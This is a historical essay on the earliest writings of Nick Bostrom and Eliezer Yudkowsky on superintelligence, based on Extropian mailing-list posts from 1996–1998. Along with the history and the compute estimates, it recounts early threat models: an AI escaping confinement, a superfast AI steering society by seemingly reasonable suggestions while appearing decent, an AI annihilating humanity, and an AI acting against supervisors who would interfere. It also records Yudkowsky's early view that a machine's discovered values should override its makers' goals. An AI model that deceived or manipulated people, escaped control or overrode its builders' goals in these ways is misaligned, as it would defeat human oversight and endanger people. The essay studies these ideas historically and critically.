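# The first writings on superintelligence and its risks by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996–2002

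## The two authors, the Extropian mailing list and how the early texts are dated

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are two of the best-known writers on the danger that machines far more intelligent than people could pose. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and reached a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky, an American, co-founded in 2000 what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote their first texts on the subject between 1996 and 2002. They drew on the same predecessors and argued with each other on the same email discussion list, so establishing who said what, and when, takes some care.

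A few terms recur throughout. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) defined a *superintelligence* as a mind far more capable than the most gifted people at almost everything, social skills and wisdom included. The definition leaves open how anyone would build such a mind (as a conventional program, a neural network or a human brain with added circuitry) and whether it would be conscious. An *intelligence explosion*, which the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965, is a runaway process in which a machine able to design machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the name *Singularity* to the point at which minds more intelligent than humans appear and the human era ends.

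### Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 1996

Bostrom grew up as Niklas Boström in Helsingborg, on the southern coast of Sweden. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) writes that Bostrom hated school, came across an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library in 1989, and then finished his last school year from home in ten weeks by taking special exams. As a graduate student in Stockholm he studied the work of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, and he later took up theoretical physics. His *CV* dates his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE) to 1996–2000. He was about 23 when he found the Extropian list. According to Khatchadourian, he had little interest in conventional philosophy, partly because he expected superintelligent minds to make it obsolete. Some twenty years later, after his book had made him famous,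 Bostrom compared it to digging with a little shovel when a giant bulldozer is coming tomorrow. His posts from 1996 are better evidence of what he thought at the time.

The earliest known of these posts, *Re: The great filter* (Bostrom, 1996), is dated 13 August 1996. It discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, another member of the list. Hanson argued that because nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading through space, some step between dead matter and such a civilisation must be very hard to pass. If life starts easily, the hard step is more likely to lie ahead of humanity than behind it. Bostrom asked what could save us from that conclusion if life had arisen independently on Earth and on Mars. He suggested that the hard step might come late in the evolution of high intelligence, or that advanced beings might prefer virtual worlds to cold and monotonous space, or expand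 in ways that we cannot see. He added that intelligent life might almost always destroy itself at a certain level of sophistication, and wrote, "It would be interesting to list the ways in which this could happen." The post does not mention thinking machines. In the surviving record, Bostrom's interest in human extinction predates his interest in AI by only three weeks.

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979 and was 17 when he wrote his first essay. Some members of the list later found this hard to believe, and in August 1999 they were still discussing whether anyone could confirm his age. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer is only nineteen years-old!!* that he had taken the SAT, the American college entrance test, in 1991 at age 11, and that his father, whom a number of science-fiction fans knew, would vouch for his birth date. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*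 (Timelines), a chronology that volunteers compiled much later, gives the same birth date.

*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), posted on the night of 18 November 1996, is Yudkowsky's earliest known post. It announced two new web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". One was the essay on the Singularity, and the other was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. Within two weeks he was asking the list to help write a pamphlet for outsiders. He expected the idea of the Singularity to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to grasp. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, a member with the pen name Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's instruction that they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon", and drily defined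 the Singularity as a poetic term about as rigorous as "sunrise".

### The Extropian mailing list

The Extropians were a libertarian wing of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of body and mind. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel traces the group to *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and T. O. Morrow launched in 1988 with a print run of 50 copies. The email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. More, a philosopher, was president of the California-based Extropy Institute, which ran the list.

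*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) sets out what members held in common "to various degrees". It calls for boundless expansion, self-transformation, "dynamic optimism", intelligent technology and spontaneous order, by which More meant free markets and voluntary cooperation in place of central control. It favours careful development of powerful technologies, but its tone is enthusiastic: "Profound technological innovation excites rather than frightens us." It also mentions a Singularity, which only "some of us" expect. More's sense of the word is looser than Vinge's. He means a time when things change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it, whether or not a superhuman mind is the cause. So when Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for this audience, they could take radical technology for granted, but they had to argue harder for its dangers than for its benefits.

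Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing member, recalled that the list began as a service for paying members, who were not allowed to copy its messages to anyone else. Yudkowsky (1999) quotes the exchange in *Re: Nextropians*. In July 1996 the list moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean. McFadzean (1996) reposted the welcome text for new subscribers, with its few rules, in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The author count leaves out people who only read the list. Well-known members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Wei Dai, and Hanson.

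Bostrom had mixed views of the mailing list's quality. In *Re: >H Dilettantism*, a post of 19 August 1996, Bostrom (1996) argued both sides. He first complained of people who made very strong claims without even a first degree in the subject, and wanted the discipline of the top fifth of academics. He then replied that this was a mailing list, not a journal, that the mixture of people was part of its fascination, and that the top twentieth would be a better standard, given how many narrow-minded fools one meets at universities. His later judgement was harsher. In 2023 he wrote *Apology for an Old Email* to apologise for a racist message he had sent to the list 26 years before. In it he recalls an unmoderated forum with occasional interesting ideas and a great deal that was silly, mistaken or offensive. He also says that he posted "occasionally", whereas Khatchadourian calls him an active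 participant.

The first five years of the list are mostly lost. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a member on 3 August 1996 that no archive of them existed and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Some members had kept private copies. Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed that a volunteer collect these and run a program to delete the words of anyone who had not given permission. When Yudkowsky learned of the gap in 1999, he compared it to the burning of a great library. He had thought the list started in 1996, so he probably hadn't joined much before the archive began. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom discovered the list in 1996. Neither man, then, is likely to have posted much in the missing years. Other people did, and an idea that looks new in the archive of late 1996 may already have been familiar to members who had joined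 five years earlier.

### What Good and Vinge had already written

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

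Good's date was wrong, and his "unquestionably" is too strong for the premises. They show that a better machine could follow the first, but not how fast, or that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If every step were much harder than the last, progress would become very slow. The condition about docility is more striking in hindsight. In the passage that later writers quote, Good gave the problem of control only half a sentence.

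In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes Good at length and says that he captured the essence of runaway machine intelligence but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that a machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He presented the paper at a NASA symposium in March 1993, and the *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter.

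Vinge saw four ways to a mind greater than ours: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biology could improve the brain itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a sharp break, by analogy with the one between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans run "what-if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would differ from us as we differ from animals. He allowed that such minds might never appear. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had estimated that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, but a minority thought that single neurons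 might compute far more than people supposed, and that the machines of the day could therefore be ten orders of magnitude short.

Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a government that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first. He then considered two ways people might keep the result under control.

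Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within years of his own time. This prisoner is only a fast human mind, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". A "strong" superhuman would differ from us in kind, as a person differs from a dog, however fast the dog thinks. The thought experiment shows that the prisoner has plenty of time, but not that he has a means of escape. If his messages could not affect anyone, he would gain nothing by thinking faster.

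The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous model. He offered this as an opinion and did not argue for the premise that safety must reduce ability. The objection is also weaker if there is only one builder.

He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result of failure and thought that others might be worse, such as human-like minds being kept for narrow uses, much as people keep animals. He did not see improving human intelligence as a safe alternative, since it might produce "a rather sinister elite", and a creature built from nothing could turn out more benign than one that had evolved through violence. His one practical comfort was that humans start the process and have some freedom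 to set its initial conditions, although he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

These pages are the baseline for anything Bostrom or Yudkowsky later said about confinement, built-in constraints, competition between builders or extinction. On 3 September 1996, in a discussion of AI that surpasses humans (the list wrote ">AI"), Hanson suggested that the police would hunt down a machine that misbehaved. Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, agreed that people could simply switch off a moderately clever machine in a laboratory. He doubted that this would work against one a million times faster than a brain, because it could steer society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing perfectly decent. Such a machine could escape by influencing the people who listened to it, a means that Vinge's prisoner lacked.

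Bostrom thought the machine's power would depend on how many regularities of human society it could discover that humans had missed, and on how close society already was to some disaster, such as an accidental virus or a spiral of hatred between China and the United States. If there were a single full-blown >AI in the world and it was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades. He assumed the malice and gave no reason in the post why a machine would want to do this.

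### How to date the early texts

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both put their essays on their own websites and kept revising them under the same titles. This practice was common. In August 1996 Hanson told the list about his paper on the hard step, and a week later, in a post titled *The Great Filter*, he apologised for changing it so often that ten readers had probably read ten different versions (Hanson, 1996).

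"Staring into the Singularity" is usually dated to 1996, yet copies of it mention the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky and two others founded in July 2000. A reader asked about this under *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications*, a list on the discussion site LessWrong, and a commenter replied that the earliest copy they could find was one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000. Passages quoted from such a copy as the work of a 17-year-old may therefore have been written when Yudkowsky was 20 or 21.

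Some pages record their own revisions. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997) is dated 9 April 1997 and lists modifications in October 1997 and September 1998. Bostrom (1998) says in *What is Transhumanism?* that he slightly revised the original and added a postscript in 2001. However, these notes do not mark which sentences are new. From 2000 on, Yudkowsky gave several of his longer texts version numbers, and these numbers distinguish one version from the next if a copy of each survives. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, shows a page as it was on the day it was captured. Its first copy of the Singularity Institute's site dates from 14 September 2000, too late to help date texts from the 1990s.

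The email archive is the best evidence for those years because posts don't change after they are sent. A post that quotes or answers an essay also records what that part of the essay said at the time. Three days after Yudkowsky's announcement, a reader, Tim Freeman, wrote to him to dispute the claim that reaching the Singularity as soon as possible should be humanity's interim goal. Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded the exchange to the list in *Interim purpose*, so the claim must have been in the pages from the start. On 1 December, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky identified a quotation about the story "Flowers for Algernon" as coming from the essay, which shows the early wording of that passage too.

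The archive has errors and omissions. *Extropians By Subject*, its index for August 2000, lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, so the date at the head of a message can be wrong. Both of Bostrom's early posts lack the sender's line, and he signed one "Niklas" and the other "Nicholas", but replies to each identify him. Hanson (1996), in a reply also titled *The Great Filter*, answered "Niklas Bostrom" by name within three hours of the 13 August post. Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, quoted the 3 September post under Bostrom's address at the LSE five hours after it appeared, and objected that a machine able to improve itself would need weeks, not decades.

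Even when a text is reliably dated, "first" can mean the first to write an idea down, the first to publish it, or the first to be cited for it. The history of the word "Singularity" shows how much these can differ. Vinge credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, says that Vinge was speaking on the idea in the 1980s and published his first article on it in 1993. When the question of origin came up on the list in November 1996, Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, credited Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and Yudkowsky answered that he had first met the idea in Vinge's postscript to a short story. Members of the list cited neither the talks nor the 1993 article.

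Bostrom wrote his warning about a malicious machine eleven weeks before Yudkowsky announced his essay. But the warning was a reply in a running discussion on a mailing list, while Yudkowsky put his essay on the web under its own title, where strangers could find and cite it. Yudkowsky's announcement proves only that the essay existed by the night of 18 November, and he may have written parts of it well before.

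## Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity", November 1996

In his announcement of 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky told the list that the essay would "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It would also explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible". He called this meaning interim because he had not been able to work out the real one and expected greater minds to find it.

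Yudkowsky had come to the subject only a few months before. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names* from the library and reading that a singularity was "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. By 1998 he thought the essay had got "large chunks of it wrong".

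The companion guide, "Algernon's Law", was named after "Flowers for Algernon", Daniel Keyes's story about a man who briefly becomes a genius after an operation. The law is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made the change already. Yudkowsky told the list on 4 December that he had invented the law.

### The shrinking doublings

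Two days before the announcement, Yudkowsky tried out the essay's best-known argument on the list. He had written that smarter beings can invent still smarter beings, so that "everything goes to infinity". Hanson objected that the task might get harder so quickly that each generation took longer than the last. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) answered with an argument about hardware alone. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, as the computer researchers experience them. It therefore reaches infinity four years after computer researchers match human ones. He called this "recursive Moore's Law", after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the computing power available at a given price doubles at regular intervals.

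The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that AIs that think exactly as fast as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, as it would have taken people. They then move to the new hardware and think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the computers are 2ⁿ times as fast, and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten doublings, they are 1,024 times as fast and the AIs have done twenty years of work. About a day and a half of the four years remains, and the next doubling takes 17 hours. Under the ordinary form of Moore's Law, computers would double in speed only twice in four years, becoming four times as fast.

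The result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of research. If each needs *r* times as much as the one before, the doublings take 2, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)², … years, and the total is finite only if *r* is less than 2. At *r* = 1.5 the limit comes after eight years instead of four. At *r* = 2 every doubling takes two years, and above that each takes longer than the last. Hanson had raised this possibility, and it means Yudkowsky was wrong to claim that recursion would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up".

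The argument also assumes that research consists only of thinking. Factories and experiments still take time, however fast the researchers think. If building each new generation took a fixed three months, the series would have no finite sum, and the doubling time would settle at three months. That would still transform the world within a few years, but computing power would never become infinite. Physical limits on hardware would eventually stop the process.

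Members of the list found several of these weaknesses before the essay was public. Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not smartness and that the step to subjective years needed a more detailed argument. William Kitchen suggested one. If computers had improved while their designers' minds stayed the same, he wrote, then the two-year doubling time reflected a fixed amount of human thought, which faster thinkers would finish sooner. He rejected this argument because the designers now had compilers, simulators and layout software that improved with each generation of machines, and because there were more designers than before. He thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time but did not expect them to make it shrink towards zero. Eugene Leitl denied that progress was steady even then, since memory access speed was hardly rising. Michael Lorrey corrected the doubling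 time to 18 months.

Ten days later Yudkowsky used Lorrey's figure in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a letter he posted, addressed to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology, the building of machines from single atoms and molecules. With doublings of 18 months, the series adds up to three years. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computing power of the day at 10¹². Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the last three years gives roughly 2025, his date for the Singularity. He also told his correspondent that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". He considered them too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

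Two years later, Hanson (1998) returned to the passage in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* and called it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth that he had seen. His main objection was that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a corresponding fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. Nor would anyone expect twice as many computer researchers to halve that time. This is only indirect evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument is about faster researchers, not more of them. A single mind that runs twice as fast does not have to divide and coordinate its work as a large team does.

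Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to prove anything technical. He agreed that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have the same abilities as people. Hanson replied that the passage was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages. Both had a point. Yudkowsky's letter to the *Fortune* interviewee shows that he did not take the infinity literally in 1996 either, but twelve days before that letter he had offered Hanson the same argument as a sufficient answer.

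Kitchen's objection depends on how much people speed up when they have better tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, written much later, Yudkowsky noted that he did not work at Intel, but guessed that giving its engineers computers ten years older or newer would change the doubling time by about a month. If that guess is right, the historical doubling time does mostly measure human thought, as the argument requires.

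### Minds that differ in kind

Faster thought alone would give what Vinge in 1993 had called weak superhumanity, but Yudkowsky wanted to show that greater minds would think different kinds of thoughts. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, quoted the essay's definition of smartness as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, finds obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. These depend on its "semantic primitives", the simplest units it thinks with, and on the structures it can build from them. He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the one between P and NP in computer science, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly.

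Yudkowsky then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", in which the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. After one such step, a mind would take in all of human knowledge at once, as people see a picture without assembling it point by point. He thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, by automating the old structures and building new thoughts out of them. He left open whether anyone could invent a truly new layer of structures on top, and admitted that he had come up with the idea in perhaps thirty seconds.

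The rest of his evidence was personal. Yudkowsky wrote that he could appreciate Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* but could never match it, and that years later he was still finding things in it that he had missed. He had also once spent days on a small program when he felt his abilities were impaired, and recently he had repaired it and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference a few hundred times larger. The stories show how widely ability varies among people, and even within one person, but not that anything is beyond comprehension, since Yudkowsky did understand what he had missed in Hofstadter once he noticed it.

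Damien Sullivan, the member who wrote as Twirlip of Greymist, pressed this point in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* (Sullivan, 1996). He started from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He thought many people could act as universal Turing machines. If so, the "Powers" (Vinge's word for superintelligent beings in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*) would differ from us as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. A broad-minded person with enough time and data could then understand anything a Power did. Sullivan later used Yudkowsky's terms to make the claim more precise, saying that the Powers would be vastly better at inventing but equal to us in what they could comprehend.

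Yudkowsky asked whether someone who had no visual cortex, and could not even remember seeing, could comprehend an Escher picture. He answered "Yes, but only intellectually", as a puzzle about constraints. Similarly, he suggested, a human with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to trace the workings of something a Power had invented offhand. Sullivan took a later version of this reply as a concession, because Yudkowsky now allowed that people could eventually simulate a Power, whereas a dog given a billion years would not arrive at human thought.

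Sullivan was right about what is possible in principle. Yudkowsky's version is still bad enough for anyone with a normal lifespan, but it is a weaker claim than the "utter incomprehensibility" he had announced. It also doesn't imply that discussing life after the Singularity is futile. Finney (1998), in *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, observed that butterflies avoid large animals, and so often escape human collectors, without understanding anything about people. Humans might likewise predict the few things that matter most to them about greater minds.

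### Which passages date from 1996

Most people read the version dated 27 May 2001, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Posts and letters from the time show that some of its themes and wording go back to the essay's first weeks.

| Part of the essay | Earliest dated evidence |
|---|---|
| Reaching the Singularity as the interim meaning of life | Yudkowsky's announcement, 18 November 1996 |
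| The shrinking-doubling argument, in some form | Yudkowsky's letter, 28 November 1996 |
| "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend" | Sullivan, 29 November 1996, apparently quoting the essay |
| The definitions of smartness and of a Perceptual Transcend | Yudkowsky, 3 December 1996 |
| The doubling passage with the date 2035 | Hanson, 18 September 1998 |
| The opening question about AIs doing the research | Yudkowsky, version 1.2.5, 27 May 2001 |

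The doubling passage is the hardest to date. Hanson copied it in 1998 from the web address that Yudkowsky had put under his posts in December 1996. By September 1998 Yudkowsky's signature pointed to a different site, so Hanson may well have been reading an old copy, but nothing proves it was the original. In the passage, computers reach human equivalence around 2035. The next doublings take two years, one year and six months, and "six months later" computing power becomes infinite, which agrees with the sum of four years. The 2035 date does not match the letter, whose figures would put human equivalence at about 2030 even with two-year doublings, so Yudkowsky must have started from different estimates.

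Version 1.2.5 opens with the question "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the next lines, in which speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years. This passage is much closer to the list post of 16 November 1996 than to the text Hanson copied. The line about "years of work" is new, and it states the step that Hanson had found missing. On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes all the versions of this essay.

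The passages that can be dated to 1996 do not name any predecessor. In his posts, Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the idea of the Singularity and Hofstadter with showing him what a greater mind feels like from below. But he complained that when he read Vinge's accounts of superhuman minds, he felt he was staring through the page into Vinge's own mind. He did not mention Good, Bostrom or Clemmensen in these passages. Clemmensen had written an essay on the subject in April 1996.

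### What would happen to people

None of the passages that can be dated to 1996 warns that intelligent machines might harm people. In the letter about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky wrote that "human history ends in less than thirty years", but he meant that the era of merely human minds would be over, and he offered this as news for a reader interested in the far future. He later recalled having been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become a Power himself.

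That December, Yudkowsky instead predicted a catastrophe from nanotechnology, which he wrote would turn the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. To protect against disaster, he wanted people to increase intelligence as soon as possible, starting with human intelligence. He doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI at all, and he thought enhanced humans could then handle the other technologies.

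Yudkowsky's confidence in the Powers rested on an argument about goals. He wrote that most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, for example, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A mind able to question every goal would look for one that justified itself, which would be the Meaning of Life. He expected it to be the same for every mind, as an explanation of consciousness would be. He thought a Power that found it would be ethical, as long as the discovery could override the goals its makers had built in. He therefore opposed fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Vinge had objected that such rules would make a machine less able, whereas Yudkowsky feared that they might stop it from acting on what it had found to be right.

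Yudkowsky admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers without ethics, and that much would depend on how far a Power could redesign itself. He thought that any mind capable of threatening humanity would be bound by the Meaning of Life, but called this "just my professional opinion". He attributed people's fear that greater minds would brush them aside to an evolved paranoia about being replaced, which he thought the Powers had no reason to share.

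In one post Yudkowsky did describe machines killing people. He wrote that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it, and if human lives had none, then "ethically speaking" he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". Bostrom's September post had assumed that the dangerous machine was malicious, whereas Yudkowsky's Powers could kill people without malice, just because they had a use for the material. But Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, and he presented it as an outcome to accept if it did.

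Sullivan replied, "I care." He also asked how Yudkowsky, without knowing what the Meaning was, could assume that a Power that found it would be ethical. Even if a purpose binds every mind, it might not require keeping human beings alive.

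## Bostrom's forecast "How Long Before Superintelligence?", 1997

In 1997 Bostrom wrote about what a superintelligence would want and when someone would build one, questions Yudkowsky had also tackled. He addressed its motives first, in a January post to the list and a philosophy paper that spring, and finished his forecast in December.

### Motives and extinction in "Predictions from Philosophy?"

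Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently powerful mind to discover the same Meaning of Life and act on it. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, a post of 28 January, Bostrom (1997) started instead from how people might build the machine. He used the word "autopotent" for a system that understands its own design and can change any part of it. If its builders reward such a system with pleasure for solving a physics problem, and pleasure is what it ultimately wants, it can skip the physics and switch the pleasure on directly, at full strength, for as long as it likes. It will then have no interest in the problem or in anything else. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent system could be an egoistic hedonist, and that its ultimate goal would have to lie outside itself. A machine that wants the problem solved gains nothing by making itself feel pleased or falsely believe that it has succeeded.

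The argument works because the machine judges every possible change to itself by the goal it already has. It leaves open how builders could give a machine such a goal, and which goal would be safe. More broadly, Bostrom warned against assuming that human psychology carries over to superintelligent minds. He wrote that a mind that can attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to something useful, such as its own safety or acquiring more computing power. Many people supposed instead that such minds would devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits.

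Almost the same passage appears in "Predictions from Philosophy?", in which Bostrom proposed that philosophers should help to predict the future. The January post had already suggested that such a machine could also be given the value that tampering with its own motivation is bad, which the paper calls "stability". In the paper, Bostrom added the condition that the pleasure-seeking machine takes the direct route only if it is convinced that its human supervisors will not interfere. He did not go on to consider a machine that thinks they will interfere, which would have a reason to stop them.

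The surviving text is the version Bostrom last modified in September 1998, and only some of its parts can be dated. The January post proves that the motivation passage is older than the paper. A remark that physicists at MIT had built the first atom laser a month earlier also fits early 1997. The section on transhumanism mentions a conference held that summer, so Bostrom must have added to it or rewritten it after April. His estimate of a more than 50% chance of superintelligence within 40 years could come from any of the versions, so the 40-year period ends in 2037 or 2038.

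The paper lists about twenty questions for a future "philosophy of superintelligence". One is whether programmers could make such a mind good or philanthropic, or whether rules requiring this would conflict with the flexibility of its thinking. Others are whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. Bostrom left these questions open, apart from the remarks on motivation.

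Most of what he wrote there about extinction is not about thinking machines. He began with the Doomsday argument of the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Two urns illustrate the reasoning, one with ten numbered balls and the other with a million. You draw a ball from one of them, without knowing which, and get number 7. That draw is 100,000 times more likely from the small urn, so the probability that you have the small urn rises from one half to 0.99999. Carter and Leslie reasoned the same way about people. Someone who is roughly the sixty-billionth human ever born should think it more likely that 100 billion people will ever live than that many trillions will. Bostrom had once thought he could explain what was wrong with this argument, but was no longer certain.

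The Doomsday argument does not specify a cause of extinction. Bostrom suggested that nanotechnology could cause it through the accidental escape of self-copying machines, terrorism, or a stand-off between armed powers. Superintelligence was relevant because either technology could quickly lead to the other. He also considered the possibility that machines in every advanced civilisation might seize power, or persuade governments, and then stop these civilisations from colonising space. In a footnote, he allowed that people might not regard the replacement of humanity by "something arguably superior" as a doomsday. The paper keeps the idea of a clever, manipulative machine from his September 1996 post, but not the claim that a malicious machine could annihilate humanity.

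### The announcement and the two versions

In *Genius dogs*, posted on 5 October 1997, Bostrom (1997) told the list that he was writing a paper on superintelligence. He wanted to explain why it might well arrive within 30 or 40 years even without nanotechnology, and then to discuss what it might do and whether people could control it. He also invited comments on whether a dog's brain could become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. He suggested training twenty poodles to perform the basic steps of a Turing machine, uploading them (copying their minds to a computer), and having them carry out an intelligent program. The output would be whatever most of the dogs chose, since they would not all get bored at the same moment.

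Yudkowsky (1997) replied the same evening, in *Re: Genius dogs*, that the program would be the intelligent thing, whoever carried out its steps. He referred Bostrom to "Staring into the Singularity", which he said answered all of his questions.

Version 1.1 of the finished paper (Bostrom 1997) is dated 10 December 1997. The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published the paper in 1998. The revised text on Bostrom's website, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), is dated 25 October 1998 and has four postscripts from that date or later. Its heading gives his affiliation as Oxford, but he was still a doctoral student in London at the time, so he must also have made changes that he did not record.

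Both versions define superintelligence much as his 1998 FAQ does. The revised text adds that companies and the scientific community do not count, however much they achieve together, because they are not intellects. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

### How much computing power a brain has

To say when computers would match a brain, Bostrom first needed the brain's own speed in operations per second, or ops. He multiplied four rough numbers:

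10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another. Bostrom gave the product as 10¹⁷ ops, although it is strictly a number of bits per second, because he counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since neurons often fire together in large groups to drown out noise, so many signals are redundant.

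Such calculations were familiar on the list. Four days before version 1.1, Witham (1997) had multiplied 10¹³ synapses by 100 calculations a second to get 10¹⁵ ops in *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*. He and another member recalled making similar predictions in the late 1970s. Yudkowsky had used the figure 10¹⁷ in his November 1996 letter.

Bostrom took a lower figure from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who based his estimate on the retina. The retina detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used these programs to estimate that the retina's work takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops. He predicted that cheap machines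 would have that much power in the 2020s.

Bostrom described the method differently, as working out the capacity of a single neuron and multiplying it by the number of neurons in the brain. The retina has about 10⁸ neurons and the brain about 10¹¹, so the multiplier would be 1,000 instead of 100,000. The result would be 10¹² ops, which a supercomputer could already reach in 1997.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist on the list, discussed neuron counts in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He thought Moravec's figure might be too small by a factor of ten or a hundred, although a smaller multiplier would make it too large. His own estimate, based on columns of about 100 neurons in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), was 10¹⁶ ops. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution could as easily make one large neuron as two small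 ones. He admitted that the retina was not typical and that he could not tell which way this biased the result. Evolution may have perfected the retina more than other tissue, but the retina also has to be thin and transparent, which limits its design.

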